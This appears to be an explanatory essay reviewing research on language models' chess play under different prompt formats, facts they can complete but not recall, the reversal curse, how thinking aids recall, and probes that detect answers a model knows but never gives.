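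Training didn't make up for a bad format in this case, but more of it might have. Commenters said that OpenAI's service probably adjusted only a small add-on to the network, and that the training set may have been too small. One reader of Dynomight's post understood an OpenAI employee to have reported that 100 training examples were enough to bring the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that's correct, chat training had done little permanent damage. In the LessWrong experiments, when the chat model was given the best prompts, its legal moves were also about as good as those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and its main weakness was that it didn't reliably follow the rules.

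Training a model to follow instructions doesn't always ruin its chess, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had such training. As Rauno points out in *Rauno's Shortform*, Dynomight found no comparable gap between base and chat models from other developers. But those models were so weak at chess that they had little skill to lose.

Differences in training data explain the weak models better than they explain GPT-4. The older text-davinci-003 received the same kind of game record as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but still made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games, including games against an opponent that moved at random, so the right format isn't enough for a model that hasn't learned to follow the game. GPT-4 had learned from games between strong players, though outsiders don't know how many, and still played at a rating of only about 1300 in chat.

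*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how little training helps when a model lacks the underlying knowledge. The team trained open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 puzzle positions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A chess network graded each move. The models stopped improving at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for specialised models rated about 1800. Each prompt gave the legal moves in standard notation and the current position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code for where the pieces stand. The team reports no measurable improvement from providing the full game record or from using UCI notation, which gives a move's starting and finishing squares, such as "g1f3" for "Nf3".

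The researchers concluded that the models had seen too little chess before this training. In a separate test without it, no model could give the correct FEN for the position after one to five further moves, though a single wrong character made the whole answer wrong. Format also affected another test, which asked for the better of two moves. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 12.7% right where guessing would give 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The version trained to follow instructions got 52.4%, so following the format better raised the score to about chance but revealed no chess skill.

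These results suggest that training data limits how well a model can play in any format, and that the chat format kept OpenAI's models from using much of what they had learned. Whether chat training also does lasting damage is still unclear. Giving a game record to the base model behind GPT-4o would test this, but in late 2024 gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the last completion model that OpenAI still offered.

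### Models that think first

Models that reason before answering can do for themselves what Dynomight's prompt did for GPT-4o. Before choosing a move, they can copy out the game, convert it to another notation, list the pieces' positions and check whether a move is legal. The prompt's format should therefore affect their play less, provided they can read the prompt accurately.

The best recent language models play chess well. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster's rating for fast games on Lichess is 2730. These ratings aren't directly comparable with Acher's 1750 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which came from estimated ratings for Stockfish. Acher notes that Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess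 federation, so the gap between the old model and the new ones is probably smaller than it looks. The newer models may also have thought at length about each move, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced its moves immediately.

Progress before that was uneven. *LLM chess*, a chess column in The Spectator, called the play in a set of games between language models "woeful", although most ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Many current tests also look nothing like a game record. In the *LLM Chess* benchmark (2025), each move begins a new conversation that can last several turns, and the model has to choose among permitted actions and give its move in UCI notation. A low score could reflect poor chess or trouble with the procedure, and the benchmark is meant to measure both.

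*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) still uses gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as its GPT baseline for predicting human moves, on the grounds that newer GPT models often make illegal moves. It cites Carlini's 2023 post for this claim, so the choice is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

A single rating for each model doesn't show how much format still matters. To measure that, researchers would need to give one reasoning model the same positions in three formats (a game record, alternating messages and FEN), with and without thinking. If the differences between formats disappeared only when the model could think, it would still depend on format, as GPT-4o did, but thinking would let it correct for this. If the differences stayed small even without thinking, newer models would have become better at using their chess knowledge in any format.

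## Facts that models can complete in context but not recall when asked

When leading language models from late 2025 read the opening of a Wikipedia article, they could supply the next fact in it for nearly every article tested. When asked for the same facts directly, they failed on about a quarter to a third. They recovered more than half of those when they thought before answering. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, conclude that the models' main weakness is now recall rather than missing knowledge. Some facts seem hard to recall from ordinary questions, but the study's definitions make the gap look larger than it would be for a typical question.

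### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues begin by asking which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. A model that can't answer "Oasis" may still answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. Accuracy scores don't separate unreachable facts like this from missing ones, although the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, but an unreachable one calls for better ways of using what the model has already learned.

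To tell these cases apart, the Google researchers built a test called WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions. It discarded facts that seemed easy to guess, and those whose questions had several possible answers according to a web search. One of the facts is about the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Question | What the model sees | Answer |
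|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the article, cut off after "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct | Only a question asking which bassist formed the band with three members of Friends Again | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with them | Love and Money |

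The direct and reverse questions each come in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the replies. If c replies are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Replies that are too vague to mark count as neither, so three correct replies, one incorrect and four vague ones give a grade of 0.75. The two definitions are then:

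- *Encoded:* g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the passage.
- *Known:* g(q) > 0.5 for all four open questions that leave it out.

The models answered the encoding questions without thinking, so that they couldn't infer a fact they had never learned. They answered the other questions both with and without thinking. Their answers place each fact in one of five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models.

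| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
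| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They encoded but couldn't recall 24% to 34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with it.

The largest Gemma model directly recalled about 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 6% for the smallest. Calderon and colleagues also conclude that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them, because recall failures grew from 13% to 32% of all facts between these two models. But the smallest model had fewer of these failures because it had encoded few facts.

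Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones.

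The researchers compared the two wordings in 104 tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Under that correction, a difference in only one test would have needed a p-value of about 0.0001 to count as significant, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. The tests also compared overall success rates, which can hide opposite changes on individual questions, as in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Still, a model that had learned a fact from Wikipedia did about as well with a casual question as with one that borrowed Wikipedia's phrases. Similarity to the source text therefore doesn't seem to matter much for recall, and the direction of the question mattered more.

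### Either of two, or all four

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each question independently 90% of the time, with or without the passage. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts would count as encoded, but only 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. These figures are close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%, even though the hypothetical model is as accurate at recall as at completion.

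Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions explain less of the gap than this. The published figures for GPT-5 limit how much they can explain. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for about 17% of its encoded facts, at least one reverse question for 26%, and at least one of the four questions for 35%. If it always failed both wordings together, it would fail an average question for about 22% of encoded facts, and if it never failed both, for about 11%. Requiring a pass on all four therefore accounts for roughly 14 to 25 of the 35 percentage points. The remaining 11 to 22 points are a better estimate of how often GPT-5 fails an ordinary question about a fact it can complete in context.

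The same figures imply that only about 8% of GPT-5's encoded facts failed in both directions (17 + 26 − 35). For most of the facts it didn't "know", GPT-5 could answer both wordings of either the direct or the reverse question. The other large models were similar, with 15% to 30% of their unknown facts failing in both directions. If GPT-5 can answer a direct question about a fact, ordinary questions can reach that fact, even if GPT-5 fails the reverse question. The 8% are better candidates for facts that appear only under a particular framing, though a wider range of questions would probably reach some of those too.

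The definitions also distort the comparison between rare and popular facts. Encoding requires passing only one of two questions, which pushes scores together near the top, while recall requires passing all four of its questions, which spreads scores out. If results were independent, Gemini 3 Pro's recall scores of 63.3% for rare facts and 84.6% for popular ones would correspond to pass rates of 89% and 96% on each question. Its encoding scores of 94.5% and 99.5% would correspond to 77% and 93%. Popularity would then matter more for completing a fact than for recalling it, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Independence is an extreme assumption, so this doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, but pass rates for single questions would be a fairer basis for it.

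Calderon and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on the 0.5 threshold. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at a threshold of 0.99, so their completions weren't borderline successes. Recall failures became more important as the threshold rose. But the check didn't remove the difference between passing either of two questions and passing all four.

### How much the passage helps

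A model might also infer the answer from the passage it is completing. The passages averaged 116 words, and even one that doesn't contain the answer can narrow the possibilities. For example, an article about a Glasgow band makes a Scottish surname more likely than a Japanese one. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, but they relied on a language model to judge which answers were guessable.

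Results from the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, give a rough idea of how much clues in the context can help. The model completed 14% of the facts in context but recalled only 1% without thinking. Even if it had learned none of the facts, clues alone would have let it complete only 14%. A stronger model could make better use of the same clues, but nobody has measured how much better.

The clues would have to work very well to explain the whole gap, though. Let F be the share of facts that a model lacks and s the chance that the passage lets it complete such a fact anyway. The share it fails to complete is

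F × (1 − s)

For GPT-5 this was 4.7%. If clues work half the time, F is 9.4%, and about 5% of the facts count as encoded when they aren't. For clues to account for all of the 34% of facts that GPT-5 encoded but didn't recall without thinking, they would have to work 88% of the time. That seems unlikely, because the facts were chosen for being difficult to guess. A direct test would use passages about events after the model's training data ended, since the model could complete those correctly only by using the clues.

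### The reversal curse

The difficulty with reverse questions was already well known. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. They invented celebrities that no model could have read about and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities and the description for others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

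| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training sentences gave a person's name before the description, asking who fit the description didn't make the right name more probable than a random one. Larger models and more varied training sentences didn't help.

The way models learn explains much of this. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the network to predict the description from the name. A reverse question requires it to predict the name from the description. Bayes' rule links the two probabilities:

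p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the network follows this rule. The same models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic.

The curse is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of questions about 1,000 celebrities, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When researchers asked about the same pairs in reverse, GPT-4 named the child in only 33% of cases, even with ten tries per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise as her son. GPT-4's privacy training might have caused some of the failures, but Llama base models without such training had the same difficulty. The most likely cause is that people write about Pfeiffer mostly in articles about Cruise, where his name comes first. GPT-5's gap of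 nine points on WikiProfile is much smaller, perhaps because its training data includes many of those facts in both orders.

Changing the training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned by filling in gaps in text, gave the right description for about 80% of names in a reversal test on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. Those models did far better on reversed facts than models trained with the same amount of computation on normal text alone. If ordinary training does not build the reverse link, no rewording of an open question should recover it.

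The results are more complicated with multiple-choice questions. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with both open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the range of the models' scores when they had to supply or choose the name that matched a description. With four options, guessing would give 25%.

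| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3% to 3.9% | 65% to 78% |
| Description, then name | 85% to 94% | 22% to 31% |

Models trained with the name before the description almost never produced the name, but they could usually pick it from a list. Models trained with the description first could produce the name but did no better than chance at picking it from a list.

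Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a tendency to start from names. A multiple-choice question puts four names in the prompt. If the model has learned to go from a name to a description, it can pick the name whose description fits, without needing the reverse link. If it has only learned to go from description to name, starting from the names doesn't help. When the researchers asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even for people whose descriptions had come first in training. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

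On WikiProfile, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had learned the association in both directions but struggled to recall it in one. The explanation from Lin and colleagues suggests a more cautious reading, because a model choosing between Oasis and three other bands could recall where each one first played, which uses only the forward link. The model does have enough information to answer the reverse question. But it needs to see the answer among the options to use that information, so multiple choice can't show that a different open question would have elicited the answer.

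### What thinking recovers

By thinking before it answers, a model can find an answer without being given a list, because it can write its own candidates and check them. On WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Recall improved most where it had been worst. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two.

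These questions shouldn't need several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking might help. It could make the model's answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by chance. It could also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it find a fact it had stored. More varied answers can't be the main reason, because these models got the same question right more consistently when they could think. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models hadn't encoded, which is what we would expect if it mostly retrieves stored facts. But inference is harder to rule out, because a model that lacks one fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

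Some of the recovered facts might also have passed a second attempt without thinking. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time on every question about a fact, it has about a 79% chance of passing all four. About one time in five, the fact would count as not known, although the model would probably pass on the next attempt. Rerunning the failed questions without thinking would show how many of the facts could be recovered just by trying again.

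Prompting a model to think worked less well than training it to think. When the researchers asked the Gemma models to reason step by step, the models answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly every time, as they would if they were just trying more possibilities. GPT-4.1 improved slightly on both measures. The models also differ in size and other training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to think.

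### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by switching thinking on and off in the same model. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA test, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for things like the author of a book. They took 100 answers to every question in each mode and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, this is

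pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A question with two right answers out of 100 has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@50 of 75%. The measure can pick up facts that a model rarely produces, but it also gives credit for lucky guesses.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models tested, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, although there were only about 100 multi-step questions.

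The team then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. This resembles the experiment with unrelated text that could explain why GPT-4o plays better chess after copying out the game. The repeated sentence contains no useful information, but accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching to thinking mode. The network does more computation when it has more tokens to process before answering, and it seems to use some of this computation to find facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to a length of about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

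When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with it. Its thinking contained no relevant facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web, which it couldn't do. Repeating "Let me think." many times also led to 2018, while using the sentence once led to a wrong answer. The two years are so close that chance could explain any one of these answers, so the averages across questions are better evidence.

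To test whether the content of the thinking matters too, Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract the facts from it. They removed anything already in the question and any statement that gave away the answer, then turned thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and did considerably better than meaningless text of the same length. They call the effect factual priming. When they put the facts where the model's thinking would go, rather than in the prompt, the results on EntityQuestions matched full thinking.

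One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also named Birendra without thinking when the prompt contained that list minus the statement that he was the tenth. When filler of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king. Recall is hard to separate from inference in this case, because a list of the first nine kings is a cue for the tenth.

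The first filter left the answer's name in any fact that didn't link it to the question, which could have made the right choice easier. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less than before but still clearly more than the filler. Related facts seem to help even when they don't mention the answer.

The relative size of the two effects depends on the measure. With full thinking, 27.9% of single answers were correct on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, based on slightly smaller sets of questions. By that measure, meaningless text produced at least three-quarters of the gain from full thinking. The argument that content drives most of the gain relies more on pass@k, where a list of related names could also help by suggesting better guesses.

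A model's thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The gap was then much smaller, with a fitted line whose slope was about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. Random variation in the scores can flatten such a line, so the true effect of a false fact may be even smaller. Counting only answers whose thinking contained correct facts and no false ones raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

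### Getting a model to use what it can recall

Even a fact that a model can recall may not affect its other answers. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. They did the same for nine other quantities, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities. Every model's direct comparisons were right less often than comparisons based on the numbers it had given.

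The models relied partly on shortcuts. They favoured better-known names, and the order of the names affected their answers even more. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Larger models relied more on their numbers, especially when the numbers were accurate. Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down both lengths and compare them. Asking for it made all the models use their numbers more and narrowed the difference between large and small models.

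Telling a model to think improves simple recall much less if the model already thinks by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the words "think step-by-step" to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Across four models, the average gain was 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2 improved from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. Scores rose in all eight comparisons, but only four of the gains were statistically significant. Preventing the three open models from thinking lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average, so most of the benefit of thinking came from what they already did without the instruction.

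Further training improved recall more. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and it gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on. On the much harder SimpleQA, it gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Training the model to imitate its own earlier correct reasoning produced only part of the TriviaQA gain, 3.7 points.

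The training didn't produce the rich chains of related facts that Gekhman and colleagues found helpful. The model's thinking grew only from about 94 tokens to 107, and in many of the newly correct replies it reached the right answer sooner. It may have become better at choosing between answers it was already considering. If so, its original thinking had often included the right answer without settling on it.

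## Answers that a probe ranks first but the model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models and found some questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 tries, even though a classifier trained on its internal states ranked the right answer above every wrong one. They call this hidden knowledge. A model can't choose the right answer if it never generates it. The results are fairly good evidence that the models contain information missing from their answers, but much weaker evidence that no prompt would bring it out, because the study asked each question in only one way.

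### Reading truth from internal states

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a right answer is to ask it. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability, called P(True), that they would call the answer true. The models were fairly well calibrated, so answers rated at 70% should be right about 70% of the time.

A probe skips the model's reply. It takes the vector h from one layer of the network and computes

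p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually set w and b using answers they have already marked right or wrong. Burns and colleagues found a way to do without the marking, which they describe in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and looked for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ minimised

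(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The right-hand term rules out the useless solution of giving both 50%.

Properties other than truth also fit this description. Whether a statement contains "Yes" or "No" fits it perfectly, so the method removes that difference before training. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may also be something other than knowledge, such as whether most people would agree with the statement.

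Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on answers marked right or wrong and found that they work best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. P(True) reached at most 0.74. The probes transferred poorly between tasks that needed different skills, which suggests no single internal marker of truth exists.

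To find out whether a model encodes a right answer that it never gives, researchers have to compare different answers to the same question. A high AUC across many questions isn't enough, because a probe could do well just by recognising the topic. If a model is usually right about capitals and wrong about record labels, the probe could detect that an answer about a record label is probably wrong even if the model contained no trace of the right one.

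### Counting pairs of answers

That is what Gekhman and colleagues do. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each one, and define the model's knowledge as

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use anything inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K on those facts than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

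One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored two right answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table leaves out a fourth wrong answer, Stellantis.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
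|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

By probability, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", but "Volvo Buses" doesn't score higher than any wrong answer, so K is 0.33. P(True) gives a K of 0.5, because the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count as a correct ranking. The probe ranks every pair correctly, so its K is 1.

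K depends only on the order of the scores, so a K of 1 doesn't mean that the probe was confident. The probe scored Volvo Buses well above the rest but still gave it less than an even chance of being right, and it scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group", at 0.080 to 0.065.

### A thousand tries at each question

The study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all trained to follow instructions. Each model answered about 1,700 questions asking who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They took each model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. For 64% of questions, the reference answer wasn't among these answers, so they added it by hand. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers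 checked its verdicts and found that more than 99% were accurate.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. When asked to check answers, Llama could often recognise right ones that it was unlikely to generate.

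On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions with only wrong samples, when counting only cases where no other wording of the right answer came up either and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck can explain little of this, because the tallies for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would almost never put the right one first.

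They also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| How the final answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A right answer whenever there is one | 44.3% |

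The probe's 12% relative gain over greedy decoding is only 2.5 percentage points, and its gain over choosing the most probable answer is 1.4 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so we can't tell how much of the gain the model could have achieved by checking its own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, reports that choosing answers with a probe worked about as well as majority voting.

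The probe picked a right answer on 23.7% of questions, against a maximum of 44.3%. The gap is the roughly 21% of questions on which a model produced a right answer at least once but the probe failed to pick it. This happened more than twice as often as the probe recognising an answer that the model never produced. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right answers were guesses, so sampling 1,000 times can also overstate what a model knows.

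### What the probe might be reading

A trained probe can pick up patterns unrelated to the fact being tested, and the researchers took several steps to prevent this. They trained it on 2,000 separate questions, filtered to avoid overlap with the facts in the test. The model had answered all of these questions correctly, and each supplied one right and one wrong answer, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which questions were hard. It also couldn't simply have learned to favour probable answers, since it ranked some very improbable ones first.

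According to *Excess Separability* (2026), probe accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a control. One standard control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, which shows how much the probe can learn by itself. This control would probably add little here, because a simple linear probe can't have memorised facts it never saw.

A more useful control would show the probe each answer without its question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) did this with logic problems, where a probe had to tell valid conclusions from slightly altered ones. The probe's AUC was 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of the signal came from the conclusions alone. Similarly, if a model represents well-known authors differently from invented ones, a probe could favour real authors without any information about who wrote the book.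 The wrong answers used in training make this more likely, because the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 2, which produces stranger text. A preference for real names can't explain why the probe rejected BMW, a real company. But "Volvo" appears in the question, so a probe that favoured answers resembling the question would also have got that example right.

Another control is to train the probe on a different model's internal states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on other models' states generally did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. On questions where two models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A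 model's states therefore do seem to hold some private information about facts, but most of what such a probe detects is also available from other models' states. The same test on candidate answers would show how much of the ranking in *Inside-Out* depends on the particular model.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model's internal states reflect whether it is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true. When LLaMA's errors came from recalling a false association, detectors had AUCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69. This is a serious problem for lie detection but matters less for hidden knowledge, because a stored link between the B58 and Volvo Buses is roughly what we'd mean by the model having the fact. It would help to know whether the models' training data contained these facts, but *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of this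 kind rarely check their conclusions against that data.

### Whether the outputs already contain the answer

Villuri and colleagues think most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B to judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and it replied "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" separated them with an AUC of 0.89, without any training. This difference was generally higher for valid conclusions, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "YES".

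Choosing a new cut-off based on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the scores so that about half fell on each side of zero. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%. In this case, ordinary prompting recovered most of what the probe had found.

The gap between the probe and the output scores also shrank with model size, from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.008 for Qwen3-8B. On maze problems too long for the smallest model to solve, the probe found almost nothing, which suggests that the method doesn't detect hidden knowledge where there is none.

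A badly placed cut-off can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, though. Moving the cut-off changes which answers the model accepts but not their order, and K depends only on order. The tasks also differ, since a model can work out a conclusion from premises in the prompt but has to have stored who wrote an obscure book.

The logic experiments expose a weakness in how Gekhman and colleagues measured P(True). Their prompt asked the model to reply "A" if the proposed answer was correct and "B" if it wasn't. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the scores of larger models could reverse. With one order of options, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, which is almost perfectly backwards. P(True) can't have failed that badly in *Inside-Out*, since it beat the other external scores. But hidden knowledge is supposed to exceed every external score, and *Inside-Out*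 tried only one wording of P(True), the best of them. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead might have narrowed the gap.

Other studies differ on how much internal states add. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding them to output-based information raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On another task the gains were below 0.005, but the outputs alone had left little room for improvement. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) finds that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, encode correct answers that they fail to choose.

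### Recognising an answer and recalling it

The definition in *Inside-Out* averages K over every way of phrasing a question, but the experiment used one phrasing to save computation. A thousand samples from one prompt show only what that prompt can produce, and in other studies rewording changed results easily enough to turn some failures into successes. The prompt also told the model to give only the answer, which left no room for thinking. The researchers say they didn't optimise the prompt and that a carefully written instruction might work significantly better.

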